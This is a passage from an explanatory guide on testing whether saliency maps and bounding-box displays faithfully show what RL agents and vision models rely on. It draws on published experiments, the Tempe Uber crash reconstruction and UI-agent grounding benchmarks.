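2. Delete or restore pixels in order of brightness. The brightest ones should have the largest effect on the output.
3. Write the interpretation as a claim about behaviour that a test could prove wrong.
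4. Change the scene or the network, and check whether the agent behaves as the claim predicts.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the weight test for image classifiers. They randomised the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. At each stage they redrew the map and compared it with the original. One measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels by score. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

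Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised, so they could not help anyone find a fault in what the network had learned. In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation for integrated gradients also stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores, but if they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

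The outline remains because the method scales each pixel's score by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels can get large scores whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues note that some versions of LRP also amount to multiplying the gradient by the input in certain networks.

Even an untrained network can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. If $l$ is the total, its derivative with respect to one pixel is

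$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $w$ holds the nine filter weights and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. On a blank wall the filter gives the same result everywhere, so every pixel has the same derivative. At the edge of the wall the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the derivative changes with it. The edge therefore shows up on the map even if the weights are random.

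The weight test could therefore help settle the dispute over guided backpropagation that Rosynski and colleagues took up. For any particular agent, a map that only traces edges would change little when the agent's weights are randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros. An agent that learns by trial and error has no labels to shuffle, so the weight test is easier to apply to agents.

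Passing the weight test proves little, because a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator, then coloured the pixels with the random numbers, would also pass. The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), maps from before and after randomisation were more alike by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than by rank correlation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both the weight test and the label test to detectors.

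Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on game-playing agents that output Q-values. They trained one agent for each of four Atari games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders well, and Ms Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. They compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game: SARFA, LIME, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, occlusion (which covers one square patch at a time) and RISE (which covers many random patches at once).

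Most of the maps changed as the researchers randomised the network. The most important exception was the blurring method, whose maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, even though that layer turns the network's internal numbers into a choice of action. Huber and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing the blur with black circles, but that made little difference. When they scored only the chosen action, rather than all the actions together, the maps depended far more on the learned weights.

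A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that blurring a region changes the numbers in the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$. If the output layer multiplies these by a table of weights $W$, the Greydanus score is $\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. When $W$ contains independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $n$ actions, the average score is

$$\tfrac12\,n\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

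So a region that strongly disturbs the hidden layer tends to be bright on the map, whatever the output layer has learned. If the map instead shows a signed score for one action, random weights are as likely to make the region count against that action as for it, so the map changes.

LIME also appeared to fail on one of the three similarity measures, which compares the directions of edges. This apparent failure is probably harmless, because LIME gives a single score to each segment of the image, and the segments have the same borders before and after randomisation.

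### Restoring pixels in order of brightness

If a map is faithful, its brightest pixels should have the greatest effect on the output. A deletion test removes pixels from the real frame, starting with those brightest in the map, and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with a frame in which every pixel has been replaced and restores them in the same order. If the map is faithful, the output should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve of output against the share of pixels restored.

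In an illustrative frame, the robot's four objects each fill a quarter. The pedestrian adds 1.5 to the stop logit, the cyclist adds 0.5, and the cone and sign add nothing. If a map ranks the objects in that order, revealing them by rank raises the logit from 0 to 1.5 after one quarter and to 2.0 after two, where it stays, and the area under the curve is 1.63. If a map ranks them in the opposite order, the logit stays at 0 until the cyclist appears in the third quarter, and the area is 0.38.

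Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because deletion is so similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. They started with a frame filled with either black or random values and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame. They measured either the chosen action's Q-value or its advantage, which they estimated by subtracting the average Q-value of all the actions. They divided Q-values by the value for the original frame. For comparison, they scored maps made of random numbers.

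The table shows the method with the highest average area in each case, with the average for random maps in brackets.

| Game | Q-value, black fill | Advantage, black fill | Q-value, random fill | Advantage, random fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms Pac-Man | Occlusion, 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA, 1.70 (0.06) | RISE, 1.10 (0.85) | RISE, −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME, 7.48 (2.13) | LIME, 0.71 (0.07) | LIME, −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE, 0.85 (−0.76) |
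| Frostbite | Occlusion, 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA, 1.22 (0.16) | RISE, 0.92 (0.88) | None beat random maps (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME, 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA, 0.59 (0.13) | RISE, −0.39 (−1.10) | None beat random maps (0.89) |

No method did well throughout. With a black fill, SARFA was best at finding what affected the choice of action in three of the four games, and occlusion was best at finding what affected the Q-value in two. Scores also varied widely between states. For example, occlusion's average of 3.08 in Ms Pac-Man has a standard deviation of 3.2.

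The results depended heavily on the fill. The maps in the table came from occlusion and a version of SARFA, both of which used black. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion to grey in Ms Pac-Man, its Q-value result with a random fill rose from 0.54 to 2.98, while its result with a black fill fell from 3.08 to 0.32, worse than random maps. Switching SARFA to blur had a similar effect on its advantage results, which rose from −0.74 to 1.12 with a random fill and fell from 1.70 to 0.23 with a black one. A map made with one kind of perturbation therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to that kind, and may be a poor guide to its sensitivity to others.

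These scores probably overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers had used the same test, on ten varied states from Ms Pac-Man, to choose the settings. Tuning a tool before comparing it with others is reasonable, but a developer who uses default settings on a street camera should expect worse results.

For the delivery robot, the practical lesson is to choose the question before the saliency method. In the Ms Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, SARFA never highlighted the displayed score, while all the other methods often did. Both results make sense because the score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

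### Writing a claim that can fail

A map can pass both tests and still lead its reader to a false conclusion. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed a pool of 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps of game-playing agents as evidence. In all 46, researchers took bright areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on. In 40 (87 per cent), they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further evidence for only three of the 46 (7 per cent).

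Those three show that testing a claim can take little work. One group thought that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, so they watched it play and found that suffocation was its main cause of death. Another suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside a path it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, the same group turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them.

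Many of the other claims would be hard to test. One paper described a racing agent that "celebrates in advance" when its saliency moves from the cars to the mileage counter. Another claimed that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show that an agent had not made such a mistake.

They recommend writing every claim in a fixed form:

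$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\ \text{are salient}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{agent has learned}\ \{\text{representation } R\}\ \text{resulting in}\ \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

For the robot, $X$ might be the cyclist, $R$ the ability to identify cyclists in the robot's path, and $B$ stopping for them. If the claim is true, the robot should stop when the cyclist approaches from the other side or wears a different jacket, and it should carry on when she is absent and nothing else is in the way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it stops in 20 of 20 runs for the original cyclist, in 19 of 20 when she approaches from the other side, and in 4 of 20 when she wears a black jacket. The claim is then false, even if the original map was perfectly faithful.

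### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

Blurring the cyclist changes the image without changing the scene. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion. It can produce an image that no real scene would produce, and the network's response to such an image may reveal little about its response to real ones. They prefer a state intervention, which changes the environment and then uses the camera or game engine to capture or render the new scene.

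State interventions can go wrong too. Moving the cyclist from the left of the pavement to the right keeps her in the robot's path, so it preserves the concept under test. Moving her into the road changes both her position and whether the robot needs to stop. Atrey and colleagues call this a fat-hand intervention, because it changes something relevant that the experimenter meant to keep fixed.

They ran their experiments in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, then tested three interpretations they had drawn from the saliency maps.

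In Breakout, the saliency map was bright at the section of wall where the agent had broken through, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay about as bright when the whole wall moves sideways. But it became dimmer when the researchers moved the bricks left and brighter when they moved them right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return. They concluded that neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explained the original brightness.

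This is good evidence against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general. It's weaker evidence about what the agent does, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might have learned to aim at tunnels on one side only. Huber and colleagues also point out that when a hypothesis like this fails, it's unclear whether the map was faulty or people misread it.

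**The Amidar score.** In Amidar, a player travels along a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright as the player in the saliency maps, so perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. To test this, the researchers reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, changed it to a random number at similar intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times and recorded the first 1,000 steps.

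All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and some reduced the reward far more than others. The brightness of the score hardly differed between them. With maps that assign saliency to whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so saliency accounted for at most about 7.5 per cent of the variation in reward. These correlations are weak whether or not they are statistically significant. The text of the paper describes all but one as insignificant, but its full results give p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

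The map correctly indicated that the agent's play depended on the displayed score, but it could not show how the agent used that score or how badly a particular change to the score would affect the agent.

In saliency maps for Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid them. The researchers measured saliency and distance for five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer and further away. In the object-based maps, moving an enemy had almost no effect on its brightness, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

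Their perturbation maps show especially clearly why intervening is useful. In ordinary play, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, so nearer enemies tended to be a little brighter. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was significant for only one of them, at −0.13. Something else that varied with distance during play may have produced most of the pattern.

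Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can help people form hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. They tested one type of agent, which had no memory, in two predictable games. They warn that repeated interventions would work less well on agents with memory, which may retain information from one intervention to the next. A robot's developer can make many of the same interventions in a simulator, or by moving a real cone.

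### Editing the network

Researchers can also test a hypothesis about what a network has learned by changing the network. *Understanding RL Vision* does this with an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random. The agent sees one 64 by 64 image at a time and has no memory, so it must choose each action from the current frame alone.

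The researchers traced the agent's estimate of its chance of success back to the third of five convolutional layers. They grouped the numbers in that layer into a few features and looked at which part of the game each feature responded to. Their display coloured the features separately, so a viewer could see that a buzzsaw was lowering the estimate while a coin was raising it. This is more informative than a single bright patch, but the feature names were still the researchers' own interpretations.

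The display helped the researchers explain mistakes. The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. With no memory of the buzzsaw, the agent moved too far right and hit it when it reappeared. At another moment, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the coin feature had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. The researchers describe their failure examples as cherry-picked, and they worked out the explanations afterwards, so these cases alone don't show that the display could have predicted a failure.

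The editing experiment did test a prediction. If the buzzsaw feature really detects buzzsaws, disabling it should make the agent run into them and leave its other abilities intact. The researchers edited the weights by hand to disable that feature in one version of the agent and the feature for enemies moving left in another. They tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

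| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature disabled | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature disabled | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Disabling one feature raised failures from buzzsaws about 34-fold and did not increase other failures. Disabling the other feature raised failures from left-moving enemies about 29-fold. It also raised failures from right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are strong because a wrong interpretation of either feature would probably have produced a different pattern.

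The interpretation was also incomplete. Making the buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures than disabling the feature, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. The researchers could get only about halfway to full blindness to buzzsaws without harming the agent's other abilities.

This display may have held up better than the Breakout and Amidar interpretations because its agent trained on more varied levels. When the researchers trained on only 100 CoinRun levels, the features tended to respond to irrelevant background objects. They then trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged how many of eight features made sense. Averaged over both judges and two training runs, the share rose from 20 per cent with 100 levels to 84 per cent with 100,000. The judges were not told the number of levels but could sometimes guess it, and the researchers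 consider the link between variety and interpretability highly unproven. If the link is real, agents trained on one unchanging game, like those in Breakout and Amidar, would be especially hard to interpret.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A saliency map can identify an important object and still leave its role unclear. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a custom version of Pong in which a program keeps the opponent's paddle level with the ball. An agent could therefore find the ball's height by watching the paddle. An agent that relied on this would play well until it met an opponent that moved differently.

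The researchers measured how much saliency fell on each object as the agents learned. At first most of it was on the displayed scores. It then moved to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to the agents' own paddle, around the time their results improved. So the maps showed that the agents had depended on the opponent's paddle, which their scores would not have shown.

The saliency maps did not show what the agent used the opponent's paddle for. It might have used the paddle as a substitute for the ball, or it might have watched the opponent in order to aim where the opponent couldn't reach, as a skilful player would. Both explanations predict that the paddle would be bright on the map.

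Blurring can't easily tell these explanations apart, because the ball and the paddle carry the same information. Each may look unimportant unless both are hidden together, as with the two pedestrians who would each make the robot stop. This could have contributed to the Pong result that surprised Greydanus and colleagues, since the opponent was still in view when they blurred the ball.

A researcher could learn more from a state intervention, such as holding the opponent's paddle still while the ball moves normally. The agent would start to miss shots if it had been using that paddle as a substitute for the ball, but if it had used the paddle only for aiming, it would still return the ball and might send it to a different place.

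### Following saliency through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaces interpretation by eye, which Atrey and colleagues criticise as subjective, with measurement. Its researchers label the pixels that belong to each object in 50 frames and add up the saliency on each one. In its simpler form, the average for object $o$ is

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{p\in o}S_p(x)$$

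where $N$ is the number of frames and $S_p(x)$ is the saliency of pixel $p$ in frame $x$. They repeat the calculation throughout training on the same frames. Any change must then come from the network's weights, since the edges and colours in the frames stay the same.

One experiment used agents trained on four Atari games with four learning algorithms, with ten agents for each combination. In Breakout, saliency at first moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms, before the agents' results improved. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a store of past experience called a replay buffer, ended with about 60 per cent of saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn from recent play.

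That difference suggests that changing the bricks should harm the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. The researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of −1 means the agent lost all its reward. DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. Changing the colour of the score and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of these agents.

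The learning algorithms differ in many ways, so the comparison alone can't show where the reliance on bricks came from. The researchers then varied the size of the replay buffer. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share of saliency from about 25 to about 60 per cent, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on robustness was weaker for QR-DQN, so buffer size is probably only part of the explanation.

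In another experiment, the researchers added a second ball to the custom Pong game, then gave trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents usually went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. In one version the second ball brought no reward, yet it still received some saliency and the agents sometimes pursued it. A developer who looked only at the score might not have noticed this.

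The main Atari and Pong results also held when the researchers replaced LRP with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a frame) or blurring. The agreement with plain gradients is especially useful because gradients passed the weight test on image classifiers. The exact shares of saliency varied between methods. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more importance than the other methods did for A2C and PPO agents. In Pong, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring each put more than 60 per cent of saliency on the background.

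The evidence was weaker in an experiment with a simulated human arm, where agents had to press one of four buttons to match a coloured display. Saliency on the buttons was higher for agents trained with buttons that moved around than for agents trained with fixed buttons, which suggests that the second group had learned to rely on the feel of the arm's position. The difference was significant with LRP (p = 0.009). Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive.

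This approach largely answers the charge of subjectivity. It uses the same frames for every agent, trains many agents, compares several saliency methods and checks the main patterns against behaviour. Another team could repeat the calculation and get the same numbers, which is unlikely when people judge a heat map by eye.

But people still choose the objects. If the researchers had not labelled the opponent's paddle, its saliency would have been counted as background. An agent may also depend on distance and speed, which are harder to label than paddles and balls. An object's share of saliency can also depend on its size. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong raised its share even before training, when the agent had learned nothing about the ball.

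The frames are also a selective sample, because each must show every labelled object without any overlap. For the delivery robot, this rule would exclude every frame in which the cyclist passes in front of the pedestrian.

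## Drawing bounding boxes around what the agent detects

Researchers labelled the objects by hand in the Atari and Pong experiments, but on a street a detector labels them. A box marked "cyclist" is easier to read than a patch of colour. However, the display software discards most of the detector's output before drawing anything, and two boxes that look identical can come from different parts of a robot.

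### From candidates to boxes

A typical detector produces hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes for one image. Each candidate has four numbers that give its position and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software first discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

Several of the remaining candidates usually surround the same object. To find these duplicates, the software measures how far two boxes $A$ and $B$ overlap, using a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

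$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. If two 10 by 10 boxes are offset horizontally by 5 units, they share 50 square units and together cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so their IoU is one third. Many people expect a higher value because half of each box lies inside the other.

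Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident candidate, deletes any others with the same label that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the most confident remaining candidate. Suppose the detector has three candidates for "pedestrian", with confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. If the 0.85 box has an IoU of 0.8 with the 0.92 box, which is above the limit, and the 0.60 box overlaps neither, the display will show two pedestrians.

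This procedure can also delete the box around a real person. If two pedestrians walk close together and their equal-sized boxes are offset by 30 per cent of their width, the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. With a limit of 0.5, the software treats one of the boxes as a duplicate and deletes it. Raising the limit to 0.7 would keep both boxes but leave more duplicates around single objects. Some newer detectors learn to give each object one box and don't need this step.

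*Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) filters candidates more strictly. It uses Grounding DINO, which detects objects described in a written phrase, and keeps only the highest confidence score for each object described. That is enough to check whether a cyclist is present, but a display built this way would show only one of two cyclists.

A box with a confidence of 0.92 may not have a 92 per cent chance of being right. Developers have to check this by counting how often boxes with that confidence are correct on labelled images. The confidence also doesn't show which cue the detector relied on. Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, trained one detector on images with an artificial marker over the cars and a control detector on images without it, then compared saliency maps for the two. The boxes alone would not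 show whether a detector had responded to a car or to its marker.

### What a threshold hides

In our illustrative frame, the robot's detector finds the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.92, the shop sign with 0.88, the cone with 0.81 and the cyclist with 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the display draws boxes around the first three but not the cyclist. A viewer can't tell whether the detector missed her or found her with low confidence, and the two problems call for different repairs. A detector that missed her may need better training images or a better camera, while a lower threshold might be enough for one that found her with a confidence of 0.48.

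Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would put a box around the cyclist, but it might also put boxes around a reflection in the shop window at 0.45 and a litter bin at 0.41. The display may also use a different threshold from the policy. If the policy receives every candidate above 0.3, the robot could stop for the cyclist while the monitor showed no box around her.

One remedy is to draw faint or dashed boxes around candidates with confidence between 0.3 and 0.5. Another is to print the confidence beside each label. Both work well with four objects, but on a crowded street they could cover the people and signs that the viewer needs to see. A developer can pause the video to read the numbers, but a pedestrian in front of the robot can't. For the pedestrian, it might be better to show uncertain detections only when they are in the robot's path.

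A third remedy is to link boxes from frame to frame into a track, usually by matching those that overlap. Suppose the cyclist's confidence over five frames is 0.48, 0.53, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.49. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, her box blinks on and off. A tracker that starts drawing at 0.5 and stops only below 0.3 would show a steady box from the second frame onwards. The steady box is easier to follow, but it hides the detector's uncertainty, which the blinking revealed. A short strip of recent confidences and labels would show that uncertainty but add clutter. Trackers also make mistakes, such as swapping two people's tracks when one passes in front of the other.

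Some cars show their passengers icons of nearby vehicles and people instead of boxes. The threshold matters just as much for icons, and a neatly drawn cyclist may make the detection look more certain than it is.

### Unstable labels before the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's logs to reconstruct how its software had labelled her. All the labels after the first came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

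| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
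| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its label, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the past positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. She was crossing the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

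The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for a second because Uber, concerned about false alarms, had designed it to do so. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The operator's tablet showed only the route and the vehicle's movement. A bounding-box display could have shown a labelled box around the woman for 5.6 seconds, with the label changing several times in little over a second. This would have been a clear sign of trouble to a developer replaying the drive slowly, but someone glancing at the screen might have been reassured that the car had detected her. The display would also have needed to draw her predicted path to reveal the dangerous error.

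Drawing the boxes on the camera image might also have led a viewer to dismiss hers as a false alarm. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, so for more than 3 seconds her box would have surrounded what looked like empty road. The investigators found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the recording from the car's separate dashboard camera suggests.

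The unstable labels only partly explain the crash. A better display would probably not have helped the operator, who was looking down from about 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

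Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's past positions when the label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping past positions would have helped.

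### Four origins of a box

In the Tempe car, the route-planning software received the detector's output. Many displayed boxes have no such connection to the agent's actions, so what a viewer can conclude from a box depends on where it came from.

| Origin of the box | What the box supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate detector that the policy never uses | The detector found this kind of object here | Whether the policy's network represents the object at all |
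| A detector whose output the policy receives | The policy had this label and position available | Whether the policy used them |
| Coordinates written by the agent's own model | The model can produce this location | Whether its answer or action depends on what is there |
| Marks drawn on the input to help the agent | The agent received an image with this mark | Whether the agent linked the mark to the right object |

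*Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) describes a system that judges whether an image supports or contradicts a written claim. The system first reaches a verdict and writes a justification. A language model then extracts a short phrase from the justification, and a separate detector, Grounding DINO, draws a box around whatever matches the phrase. The detector draws these boxes after the verdict, so they don't affect it, although the paper calls them visual evidence.

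**Coordinates from the agent's own model.** Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation says its robotics models can point to objects, track them in video and draw bounding boxes. The current version is Gemini Robotics ER 2, and Google deprecated version 1.6 on 31 August 2026. These models write positions as text. An example in Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* documentation uses points in the order $[y,x]$, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In an image 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, the point [500, 250] is 320 pixels across and 360 down. A display that read the numbers as $x$ then $y$ would put the mark in the wrong place, 640 pixels across and 180 down.

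The example specifies a position and a label for each item but no confidence, so an uncertain detection of a cyclist would look the same as a certain one. It also limits the list to 10 items, so an object on a busy street could be left unmarked only because the list was full.

One model may output the coordinates while another controls the robot. Google DeepMind (2026) describes version 1.6 as a high-level reasoning model that can call a separate vision-language-action model to carry out a task.

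**Marks on the input.** Software can also draw numbered boxes on an image before the agent receives it, so that the agent can refer to objects by number. *MagiC* (2025) tested models on images marked this way, with some misleading boxes among them. The models were told to use only the relevant boxes, but they often went through every box, even after finding the answer. In other cases, they identified the right detail but attributed it to the wrong box. A robot with this fault might correctly report a moving cyclist but give the number of a traffic cone. Because the marks are part of the image, a thick red rectangle around the cyclist could also change what the robot does.

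### Measuring where models point

Many current measurements of localisation come from agents that operate screens. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that receives screenshots and chooses actions such as clicking at coordinates $(x,y)$. Software could mark those coordinates on the screenshot before carrying out the click. This marker would be unusually trustworthy because the coordinates are the action itself. It would show where the agent will click, but not why it chose that spot or what the click will do.

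Benchmarks usually count a click as correct if it falls inside a box people have drawn around the target. For models that output a box, *Zoom to Essence* (2026) applies the same rule to the centre of the box. This ignores the box's size, so a 40 by 40 box centred on a 10 by 10 button counts as correct, although the IoU is only 100/1,600, or 0.06. Such a box is good enough for clicking, but if it were displayed to show what the agent has located, it would probably cover several neighbouring buttons.

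The table shows the accuracy that three systems' developers reported. ScreenSpot-v2 uses ordinary phone, desktop and web screens, while ScreenSpot-Pro uses professional software with dense, high-resolution layouts.

| System | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Seg2Click* (2026), 9B model | 94.10% | 55.22% |
| *GroundAnything* (2026) | 95.60% | 75.96% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 97.5% | 81.5%, with zooming in |

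The systems didn't all work under the same conditions (the Seg2Click model, for instance, did not zoom in), but the gap between the two benchmarks is large for every system. A viewer who has learned to trust an agent's marks on a shopping site should be more careful when the same agent operates engineering software.

Even these figures depend on what counts as a mistake. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) carried out the clicks that three models had chosen on two working websites, a code-hosting service and a shop. They counted a click as correct if it had the same result as clicking the intended target. Of the clicks that the box rule had rejected, about one in five were correct on the code-hosting site and about one in three on the shop. Often the model had clicked another link to the same page, or the label beside a checkbox instead of the checkbox.

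On the code-hosting site, 193 instructions matched several elements that all did the same thing. On these, the models scored 28.5 to 35.2 per cent by the box rule and 90.7 to 100 per cent by result. Scoring by result raised accuracy over all the instructions by only about two points, because most targets had no such duplicates.

ScreenSpot-v2 consists of still screenshots, so Yuan and colleagues had people judge a sample of 360 rejected clicks from 11 models. Excluding undecided cases, 6.4 per cent of the clicks were correct, and on web pages the share was 14.4 per cent. The researchers estimate that the box rule lowers scores on this benchmark by 0.2 to 1.8 points. This is small, but across 29 recent papers, the median gap between a new model and the strongest earlier one of its size was only 1.15 points. A click outside the expected box may be harmless, and someone watching an agent can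 find out most quickly by checking where the click leads.

### Testing whether the model used the region it boxed

A correctly placed box may have little to do with the model's answer. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) trains a model to write points or boxes between its reasoning steps, and rewards it for correct answers and for boxes that match the right objects. The trained model did better at counting and spatial reasoning than a version that reasoned without boxes. Learning to write boxes seems to help, but this comparison doesn't show that any particular answer depends on the box beside it.

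Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this dependence directly in two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Both models write the coordinates of a region, receive an enlarged crop of it and continue reasoning. The researchers replaced each crop with one from the wrong place, keeping its IoU with the original below a limit such as 0.1, and left the written reasoning unchanged. In a separate test, they inserted mistakes into the written reasoning and left the crops alone.

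On V* Bench, which asks about small details in large images, the wrong crops lowered accuracy by 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner, but neither drop was statistically significant. Mistakes in the text lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points respectively, and both drops were significant. The final answers evidently depended much more on the text than on the crops.

The test may understate the importance of the crops, because a model might describe a crop correctly in its reasoning before the researchers replace it, and that description would remain in the text. The model also still has the full image. But the original crops were often poor evidence. Another model, GPT-4o, judged that they were relevant and supported the answer in 50 per cent of cases for DeepEyes and 26 per cent for Pixel-Reasoner.

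Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded models for using crops regardless of their quality. They trained a new model with an extra reward for small crops that contained enough information to answer the question. Wrong crops then lowered its accuracy on V* Bench by 3.66 points, a significant change, although mistakes in the text still lowered it by 17.80. Without the reward for small crops, the model chose very large regions, sometimes the whole image. A box that large will always contain the evidence, but it doesn't show the viewer where the evidence is.

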